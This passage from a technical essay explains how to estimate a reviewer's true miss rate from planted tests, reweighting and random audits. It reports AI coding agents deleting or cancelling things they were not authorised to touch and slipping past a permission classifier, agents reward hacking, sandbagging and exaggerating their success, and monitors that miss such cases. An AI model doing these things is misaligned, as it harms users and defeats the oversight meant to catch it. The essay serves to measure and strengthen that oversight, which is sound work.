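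The miss rate is three times as high on the genuine failures as on the synthetic ones, and the intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two sets contain different kinds of failure. To isolate the effect of planting, Anthropic would need to compare genuine and synthetic failures of the same kind, and its results cover only half of that comparison.

| | Genuine | Synthetic |
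|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 17% missed | Not measured |
| Data exfiltration | Not measured | 5.7% missed |

The kind of failure probably matters, because in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attempt to send passwords to an unknown website usually comes with no such apparent permission. To imitate the genuine failures, a tester would have to plant both a dangerous command and an earlier remark that could plausibly be mistaken for permission. The tester experiment only replaced the text of a request, so its 89% may be a poor guide to how well the classifier handles doubtful consent.

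The 17% could be too low, because an overeager action entered the test set only if an employee rejected it or somebody noticed it later. Anthropic also used that set to tune the first stage and choose what information the classifier would see. A classifier usually does somewhat better on the cases used to design it than on new ones.

### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

An independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a very different miss rate, 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). It used 128 requests to Claude Code that left some doubt about what the user was authorising. There were 32 versions of each of four tasks: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting old code branches and deleting stored files. The versions varied in how specific the wording was, how many targets it could cover and how much damage a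 mistake could do. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected something the user had not authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them. Auto mode also blocked 20% of the authorised actions.

The researchers call this a stress test and write that the result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. In one version, the user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812. The job `job-dev-4812-a` belongs to the user, but `job-dev-4812-s` does not, so the agent must leave it alone. The classifier sees the command but not the output of earlier commands, so it may be unable to tell who owns the second job. A person who looked up the owner could catch an attempt to cancel that job, but no reviewer could do so reliably from the user's messages and the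 command alone.

The choice of task also had a large effect.

| Task | Unauthorised actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 | 93% |

Deleting stored files accounts for more than half of the unauthorised actions, so this task largely determines the overall miss rate. Without it the miss rate would be 64%, and if all four tasks counted equally it would be 75%. In 49 of the 78 misses on this task, no command reached the classifier, because the agent could not find the usual tool for deleting stored files and instead edited a project file that listed them. Auto mode allows such edits without a check. In the test environment, changing this list counted as deleting the files. The lack of a check matters for projects in which such a file controls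 a live system, but in many ordinary projects, editing a local list would leave the stored files untouched. With all file edits excluded, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions, or 70%, and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

The definition of a failure differed too. Ji and colleagues used a mechanical rule that counts an action as unsafe if any of its targets falls outside the user's stated ticket, ownership and environment, whereas people had rejected or flagged the 52 actions in Anthropic's set. The rule counts deleting an abandoned test file with the wrong ticket number as a failure, though a person at work might not object. Auto mode missed 88% of unauthorised actions in the low-risk versions and 75% in the high-risk ones, so counting minor violations probably raised the overall miss rate, but not enough to explain most of the difference from Anthropic's 17%.

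Errors in applying the rule explain even less. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels disagreed with six. If the same share of all 253 labels were wrong, there would be about 30 errors. Even if all 30 were safe actions that the model had counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76% (85 out of 112).

These results give a miss rate for synthetic overeager actions, which Anthropic had not measured. The classifier missed 70% of those it saw, compared with 17% of genuine overeager actions and 5.7% of synthetic exfiltration attempts. Either synthetic rate would therefore have been a poor estimate of the genuine rate, the first much too high and the second much too low. Anthropic's article lists cancelling the wrong job and deleting too many branches as examples of what auto mode should block. A tester can thus plant failures of the kinds a reviewer is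 meant to block and still make them much harder to catch than genuine ones.

Other test items would produce different rates. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had requested exactly those commands. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other updated a database and deleted three of its tables. A reviewer who sees only the request and the command would miss nearly all such cases, while one who could run the command in an isolated copy and inspect the effects might catch them easily. According to *SteerBench-Work* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, whose coding agent has a similar automated reviewer, has released an open benchmark based on real incidents. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat Anthropic's test on real failures to find out which mix of items is realistic.

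### Natural and prompted misbehaviour

Some monitors read the record of an agent's whole session afterwards instead of approving each action. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built *MALT* (2025), a collection of such records for testing these monitors. It includes 103 runs in which an agent cheated at its task unprompted (reward hacking), for instance by tampering with the clock that measured its program's speed. It also includes 1,505 runs in which METR had instructed an agent to sandbag (deliberately underperform), sabotage the task or behave in related ways, and 1,014 runs that people had checked and found harmless.

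At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking, which was natural, and 78% of the sandbagging, which was prompted. Anthropic found the opposite, that natural failures were harder to catch. Both comparisons are flawed because the natural and prompted runs show different kinds of misbehaviour. METR tried to produce matching sets, but it found no natural examples of most types of sandbagging in its existing runs, and prompting models to reward hack "did not work very well".

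METR's search method may also have raised the catch rate on the natural runs. METR looked for unusual scores and suspicious keywords and had models help classify runs, all of which favour conspicuous cheating. The monitors still missed a few obvious cases that METR found by other means. Many of the prompted runs were also obvious, and METR expects real sandbagging to be subtler. Some of it might look just like the work of a weaker model, in which case no monitor could detect it from a single run. METR therefore warns that accuracy on the collection may overstate how well monitors do in practice. The monitors date from 2025 and newer models may do better, but the prompted runs would be no more realistic.

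METR did take care to disguise the prompted runs. Agents often mentioned in their reasoning that they had been told to sabotage the task, which would have revealed that the runs were planted. A second model removed these remarks, and METR put the reasoning from the natural and harmless runs through the same editing so that signs of editing would not distinguish the planted runs. Anyone who plants failures by altering AI outputs could take the same precaution with the unaltered ones. *RH-Detect* (2026) has since combined MALT with several synthetic collections of reward hacking, which could allow researchers to compare natural and artificial examples of the same kind of misbehaviour.

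More natural examples could come from ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analyses 8,600 real coding sessions. A model judged whether the agent had exaggerated its success or weakened the checks on its work without permission, for instance by adding code to a project's main version. In the public part of the data, severe exaggeration appeared in 1.8% of sessions and severe weakening of checks in 1.9%. A second model then challenged every severe case, which removes false alarms but cannot recover cases the first model missed, so the true rates may be higher.

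If 1.9% of sessions contain a severe case of evading checks, someone would have to screen about 2,700 sessions to find 52 cases, the number of genuine failures in Anthropic's set. A company with many users could do this. But if a model does the screening, a similar model used as the reviewer will probably score too well on the cases the screening model finds.

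## Estimating the genuine miss rate and its uncertainty

An organisation can get a usable estimate of the genuine miss rate by combining planted tests with a random audit. Planted tests are easy to repeat and show how well the reviewer catches each kind of failure, but they only include failures that somebody chose. The audit closely checks a random sample of ordinary work to measure the catch rate on genuine failures and see whether the planted results hold in daily work, though it finds few failures for the effort.

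In a hypothetical example, an organisation's reviewer checks 20,000 AI outputs in a month and flags 1,089 of them. Staff investigate every flag and confirm 100 genuine failures, so the other 989 flags are false alarms. The organisation wants to know how many failures remain among the 18,911 outputs the reviewer passed.

### The planted test

The organisation plants failures in every class it knows about and at every level of difficulty, using only already verified outputs. It mixes 200 of them into the month's queue with 1,000 verified clean items. It also records the planting rate, here one per 100 ordinary outputs, because the results apply only while reviewers encounter failures about that often.

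| Difficulty | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Moderate | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Hard | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The reviewer flags 50 of the clean items, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rate in daily work is also about 5%, with 989 false alarms among nearly 20,000 sound outputs.

Small classes leave a lot of uncertainty. Four catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate on hard plants of anywhere from 6% to 44% (95% confidence interval). Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If a reviewer catches all n plants, the 95% upper limit on the planted miss rate is

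1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. With no misses among 60 plants, the planted miss rate could still be about 5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, use the same "rule of three" to plan audits. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 plants without a miss.

The number of clean items matters for d′. If n plants and m clean items give the rates H and F, the standard error of d′ is approximately

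√{H(1 − H)/[n φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[m φ(z(F))²]},

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, Gan and Gan put the standard error at about 0.25 with 100 failures and 100 clean items. With 400 clean items it falls to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and a small set of clean items measures their rate poorly. The test in the table has a standard error of about 0.12.

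All these figures assume that the results on different plants are independent. If the 20 hard plants are variations on one error, the test provides much less information than 20 independent plants would.

### Reweighting to the genuine mix

The organisation next replaces the planted proportions with the genuine ones:

H_R = Σ p(x)h(x),

where p(x) is the share of genuine failures in class x and h(x) is the catch rate on plants of that class. This step assumes that the reviewer catches genuine failures in each class as often as planted ones.

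We cannot estimate p(x) directly from the confirmed failures, because the reviewer catches a larger share of the easy ones. But we can estimate how many failures there were in each class by dividing the number caught by the catch rate for that class. Suppose the 100 confirmed failures consist of 39 easy, 46 moderate and 15 hard ones.

| Difficulty | Confirmed failures | Catch rate on plants | Estimated total | Estimated share |
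|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39 | 0.95 | 41 | 23% |
| Moderate | 46 | 0.70 | 66 | 36% |
| Hard | 15 | 0.20 | 75 | 41% |
| All | 100 | | 182 | 100% |

The reviewer therefore caught about 100 of 182 failures, or 55%, instead of the 80% that the planted test gave.

The estimate is least reliable where it divides by 0.20, the measured catch rate on hard plants. If the true catch rate on hard failures is 6%, there were about 260 of them and the overall catch rate is 27%, but if it is 44%, there were only 34 and the overall catch rate is 71%. With 86 hard plants instead of 20, and a similar catch rate, the range for the overall catch rate would shrink to about 43% to 64%. An organisation that wants to know its genuine miss rate should therefore plant many more hard failures than easy ones, even though this lowers the raw score. The method fails for any class of failure that the reviewer never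 catches, and only an audit can show how common such failures are.

If p(x) comes from another source, such as last year's audit, its error carries through in a simple way. An estimated share p̂(x) in place of the true p(x) changes the result by

Σ [p̂(x) − p(x)]h(x).

Shifting ten percentage points of the mix from easy to hard failures lowers the estimate by 0.10 × (0.95 − 0.20), or 7.5 points. If auditors estimate the mix from 50 randomly found failures, sampling error in the mix alone adds a margin of about nine points in this example.

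### When the false-alarm rates differ

The reviewer in the example flags 5% of sound items both in the test and at work, so the catch rates need no adjustment for a change in criterion. If the two false-alarm rates differed, the organisation could assume that d′ stays the same and calculate the catch rate at the false-alarm rate seen in daily work. If that rate were 1%, for example, the 80% catch rate from the test would fall to about 56%.

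A more general formula allows for unequal variances:

H_work = Φ(z(H_test) + s[z(F_work) − z(F_test)]).

Here s is the slope of the plot of z(H) against z(F). Lowering s from 1 to 0.5 raises the estimate from 56% to 69%, so the step is unreliable when the two false-alarm rates are far apart and nobody has measured the slope. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With a standard error of 0.12 for d′, the 56% estimate could be anywhere from about 47% to 65%.

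Catch rates should be adjusted for the false-alarm rate within each class before reweighting, because this avoids one cause of unequal variances, the mixing of easy and hard failures. If the equal-variance model holds within each class, the three catch rates at a false-alarm rate of 1% would be 83%, 44% and 6%. Weighting them by the planted mix gives 64%, compared with 56% from the overall d′. Weighting them by the genuine mix gives 37%, compared with 29% if the classes are reweighted first and the resulting 55% is then adjusted in one step.

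No choice of slope helps if the reviewer recognises the planted failures or searches less thoroughly in daily work, as the radiologists in the mammogram study may have done.

### Sampling error and transfer error

The interval around the catch rate for planted failures covers only sampling error, the chance difference between this batch of plants and a very large batch made in the same way. For a rate of 80%, the margin is about 5.5 points with 200 plants and 0.6 points with 20,000. If the reviewer catches 44% of genuine failures, both estimates are 36 points too high. That gap is transfer error, and planting more failures of the same kind does not reduce it. The larger test may mislead readers more, because its narrow interval makes the wrong estimate look certain.

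Medical researchers have studied transfer error for decades. When doctors use a test on a new group of patients, they often assume that its hit and false-alarm rates stay the same and adjust only for how common the disease is. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) calls this "transportation by accuracy". In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a study can misrepresent a test's performance if it includes too narrow a range of ill or healthy people, a problem usually called spectrum bias.

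*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In one study, which compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. In another study, of the general population, where many people are close to the borderline between ill and well, the rates are 72% and 8%. A doctor who relied on the clinic study would expect the test to miss 3% of infections, but in the general population it misses 28%.

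A planted test can easily resemble the clinic study, with blatant errors compared against carefully verified outputs. Carrying over d′ would not solve the problem, because d′ falls from about 3.8 to 2.0 in this example.

The effect also appears in real data, although not for every test. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* attributes differences in the hit rate partly to how severe the disease is in the patients studied. In *Tailored meta-analysis*, Willis, Coomar and Baragilly (2019) combined 12 studies of a checklist for streptococcal sore throat and got an average hit rate of 51%. When they kept only the studies compatible with figures from one British medical practice, the average fell to 38–42%, depending on the statistical method. But a review cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues found a significant link between prevalence and test accuracy in only about a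 third of 23 meta-analyses.

An automated reviewer's accuracy can also change with the model whose work it checks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLMs judge whether two smaller models had answered exam questions correctly, and measured the judges by Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B, which is barely better than guessing. In mathematics, the other judge had nearly the same J for both models. An organisation that replaces its AI model should therefore test its reviewer again on the new model's outputs.

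Transfer error has no standard error that an organisation could calculate from the planted test. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) addresses a similar difficulty. Estimating a model's performance in a new population depends on an assumption that the available data cannot test, so the paper proposes varying the assumption over a plausible range and reporting how the result changes. For planted tests, a simple version is

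h_R(x) = Φ(z(h_P(x)) − δ),

where δ is how much harder genuine failures are to catch than plants of the same class, in the units of d′. Several comparisons described earlier give an idea of its size.

| Comparison | Catch rate in the easier condition | Catch rate in the harder condition | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in circuit designs | 98.2% (mutations) | 94.4% (genuine bugs) | 0.5 |
| Weapons at an airport | 90% (projected images) | 79% (real items in covert tests) | 0.5 |
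| Cancers in mammograms | 88% (separate session) | 70% (clinic) | 0.7 |
| Actions by a coding agent | 94.3% (synthetic data leaks) | 83% (genuine overeager actions) | 0.6 |

With δ between 0.5 and 0.7, a planted catch rate of 80% would correspond to a genuine rate of 56% to 63%, so the genuine miss rate would be roughly twice the 20% measured on plants. The agreement among the four comparisons is partly luck, because they mix differences in difficulty, kind of failure and reviewer behaviour, and the covert tests at the airport were themselves planted. δ can also be negative. The same coding-agent classifier caught a far smaller share of the synthetic requests with ambiguous permission than of genuine overeager actions, which gives a δ of about −1.5. An organisation that has filtered its plants for difficulty should also allow for negative values. For ordinary, unfiltered plants, the range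 from 0 to 0.7 is a reasonable starting point until the organisation has an audit of its own.

### The size of a random audit

Daily records of flagged items cannot replace the audit. Willis and colleagues use the base rate and the share of items flagged to rule out impossible pairs of H and F. This is of little use when failures are rare, and the approval rate for coding agents' actions has the same limitation. In the example, a catch rate of 80% would imply a daily false-alarm rate of 4.98%, and a catch rate of 44% would imply 5.00%, a difference too small to detect.

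Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that checking only the selected items, here the flagged outputs, cannot establish a limit on the number missed without further assumptions. Every passed output could be sound in one month and faulty in another, while the flagged outputs were identical in both. No analysis of the flagged outputs could then tell the two months apart, so auditors have to examine outputs that the reviewer passed.

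If they draw from all outputs and find m genuine failures, the margin of error on the catch rate is about

1.96 × √[H(1 − H)/m].

The margin of error is largest when H is 0.5, where 50 failures give a margin of 14 points. Finding 50 failures means closely checking about 5,000 outputs at a base rate of 1%, and about 50,000 at 0.1%. A margin of five points takes about 385 failures, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), which concerns the search for relevant documents in large collections. Finding that many would mean checking about 38,500 outputs at a base rate of 1%.

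Because staff in the example already investigate every flag, the auditors need to sample only the passed outputs. They check 1,500 of the 18,911 and find ten failures. The estimated number of misses is 18,911 × 10/1,500, or 126, so the estimated catch rate is

100/(100 + 126) = 44%.

With only ten failures, the 95% interval is wide, running from about 60 to 230 misses, or a catch rate of 30% to 62%. The audit is still enough to reject the 80% catch rate measured on planted failures. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns against relying on the point estimate alone, because a legal team might then accept a seriously incomplete set of documents as thorough. With counts this small, the interval should come from the exact binomial distribution, as it does here, instead of the normal approximation, which uses 1.96.

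Misses are also possible when an audit finds none. If the 1,500 outputs had all been sound, the rule of three would put the upper limit on misses at 0.2% of passed outputs, or about 38, and the lower limit on the catch rate at 73%. With a clean audit of 300 outputs, that lower limit would be 35%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no procedure can do much better if its guarantee has to hold wherever the failures are. Ruling out m or more misses among N passed items takes a number of checks roughly proportional to N/m, even if the auditors choose each item based on what they have already found.

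### Sampling where failures are likely

Auditors often have some idea where failures are, and can get a more precise estimate by checking more outputs there. They divide the passed outputs into groups, for instance by a risk score from another program, and estimate the number of misses as

Σ N_g k_g/n_g,

where N_g is the number of passed outputs in group g, n_g is the number checked and k_g is the number found faulty.

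The weights N_g/n_g are essential. Suppose a program marks 900 of the 18,911 passed outputs as suspicious, and the auditors check 750 from that group and 750 from the rest. They find nine failures among the suspicious outputs and one among the others. The estimate is 9 × 900/750 + 1 × 18,011/750, or about 35 misses. Treating the same 1,500 outputs as a simple random sample would give about 126. The single failure from the larger group adds about 24 misses to the weighted estimate, more than the other nine combined.

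Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this kind of sampling on 1.7 million online comments. A simple keyword filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, although it classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly. To estimate the catch rate, they used a classifier's score to group the comments that the filter had passed, and took a small pilot sample from each group to decide where further checks would be most useful. The best version needed about half as many checks as simple random sampling. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation with ten groups in which weighted sampling reduced the spread of the estimated catch rate from 0.034 to 0.014. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) favours importance sampling, which gives each item its own chance of selection and weights it by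 the inverse of that chance.

Wei and colleagues point out that a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people still judge the sampled items. This holds only if every passed output has some chance of selection. If the auditors skipped the low-risk group, they would never find failures that the reviewer passed and the scoring program rated low-risk.

### Errors by the auditors

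Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees mostly assume that auditors label every item correctly, but real auditors overlook some failures. If the auditors in the example find only 80% of the failures in the outputs they check, the number of misses is 126/0.80, or about 158, and the reviewer's catch rate is 39% instead of 44%.

False alarms by the auditors are a bigger danger when failures are rare. An auditor who wrongly calls 0.5% of sound outputs faulty would report seven or eight imaginary failures in a sample of 1,500, almost as many as the ten real ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for such errors. If auditors call a share w of the passed outputs faulty, and have a catch rate a and a false-alarm rate f, the true share is

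(w − f)/(a − f).

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in a and f. The correction works well when failures are common, but here it would subtract one tiny number from another. If an auditor made no false alarms on 200 verified clean items, f could still be as high as 1.5%, more than twice the share of passed outputs that the auditors called faulty. It is safer to have a second person check every output the auditors call faulty, which here means ten outputs.

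Estimating a is harder. The organisation could plant failures among the outputs that the auditors check, but the auditors may also detect planted failures at a different rate from genuine ones. Having a second team recheck some of the outputs by a different method is better, though both teams may still overlook the same failures. If an LLM does the auditing, the organisation needs to measure the LLM's error rates separately for each model whose outputs it checks. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting two models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them could make the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected.

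Audit results also lose their value as evidence once somebody uses them to improve the reviewer. If the organisation rewrites its review instructions to cover the ten failures its auditors found, it needs a new random sample to estimate the catch rate under the new instructions.

### A worked report

Four of the ten failures the auditors found were of a kind nobody had planted. They represent about 50 of the estimated 226 failures in the month, so unplanted classes make up roughly a fifth. With u at 20% and a reweighted catch rate of 55% for the planted classes, the overall catch rate lies between 0.80 × 0.55 = 44% and 0.44 + 0.20 = 64%.

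The organisation can now report four figures for the month.

| Basis of the estimate | Catch rate | Failures missed for 100 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test, as scored | 80% | 25 |
| Reweighted to the genuine mix | 55% | 82 |
| Reweighted, allowing for unplanted classes | 44% to 64% | 56 to 127 |
| Random audit of passed outputs | 44% (95% interval 30% to 62%) | 126 (60 to 230) |

The text under the table might read:

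> The reviewer caught 160 of 200 planted failures (80%, 95% interval 74% to 85%) and flagged 5% of verified clean items, the same share as in daily work. Because 60% of the plants were easy and we estimate that only about 23% of genuine failures are, we reweighted the results by difficulty, which lowers the catch rate to 55%. That figure depends heavily on only 20 hard plants and could be anywhere from 27% to 71%. About a fifth of genuine failures were of a kind we did not plant. None of the 100 genuine failures the reviewer caught was of this kind, though we would expect about 50 if the reviewer caught half of such failures. An overall catch rate of 44%, which assumes the reviewer catches none of them, is therefore more likely than the higher rate we would get by assuming the reviewer catches them all. The audit also gives 44%, but it supplied the share of unplanted failures, so the two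 figures are not independent. A fairer comparison covers only the planted kinds, where the audit implies 76 misses and the reweighted test 82. Our best estimate is that the reviewer missed about 127 failures this month, and the audit puts the number between 60 and 230. These figures assume that the auditors overlooked nothing, so the true number may be higher. Next month we will plant the newly discovered kind of failure and at least 80 hard ones.

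Suppose the organisation can tolerate 50 missed failures a month. With the planted catch rate of 80%, 100 caught failures imply 25 misses, and the organisation would leave the review as it is. With a catch rate of 44%, they imply about 127 misses. Even the lower end of the audit's interval, 60 misses, is over the limit, so the organisation should add another check before it relies on outputs this reviewer passes.
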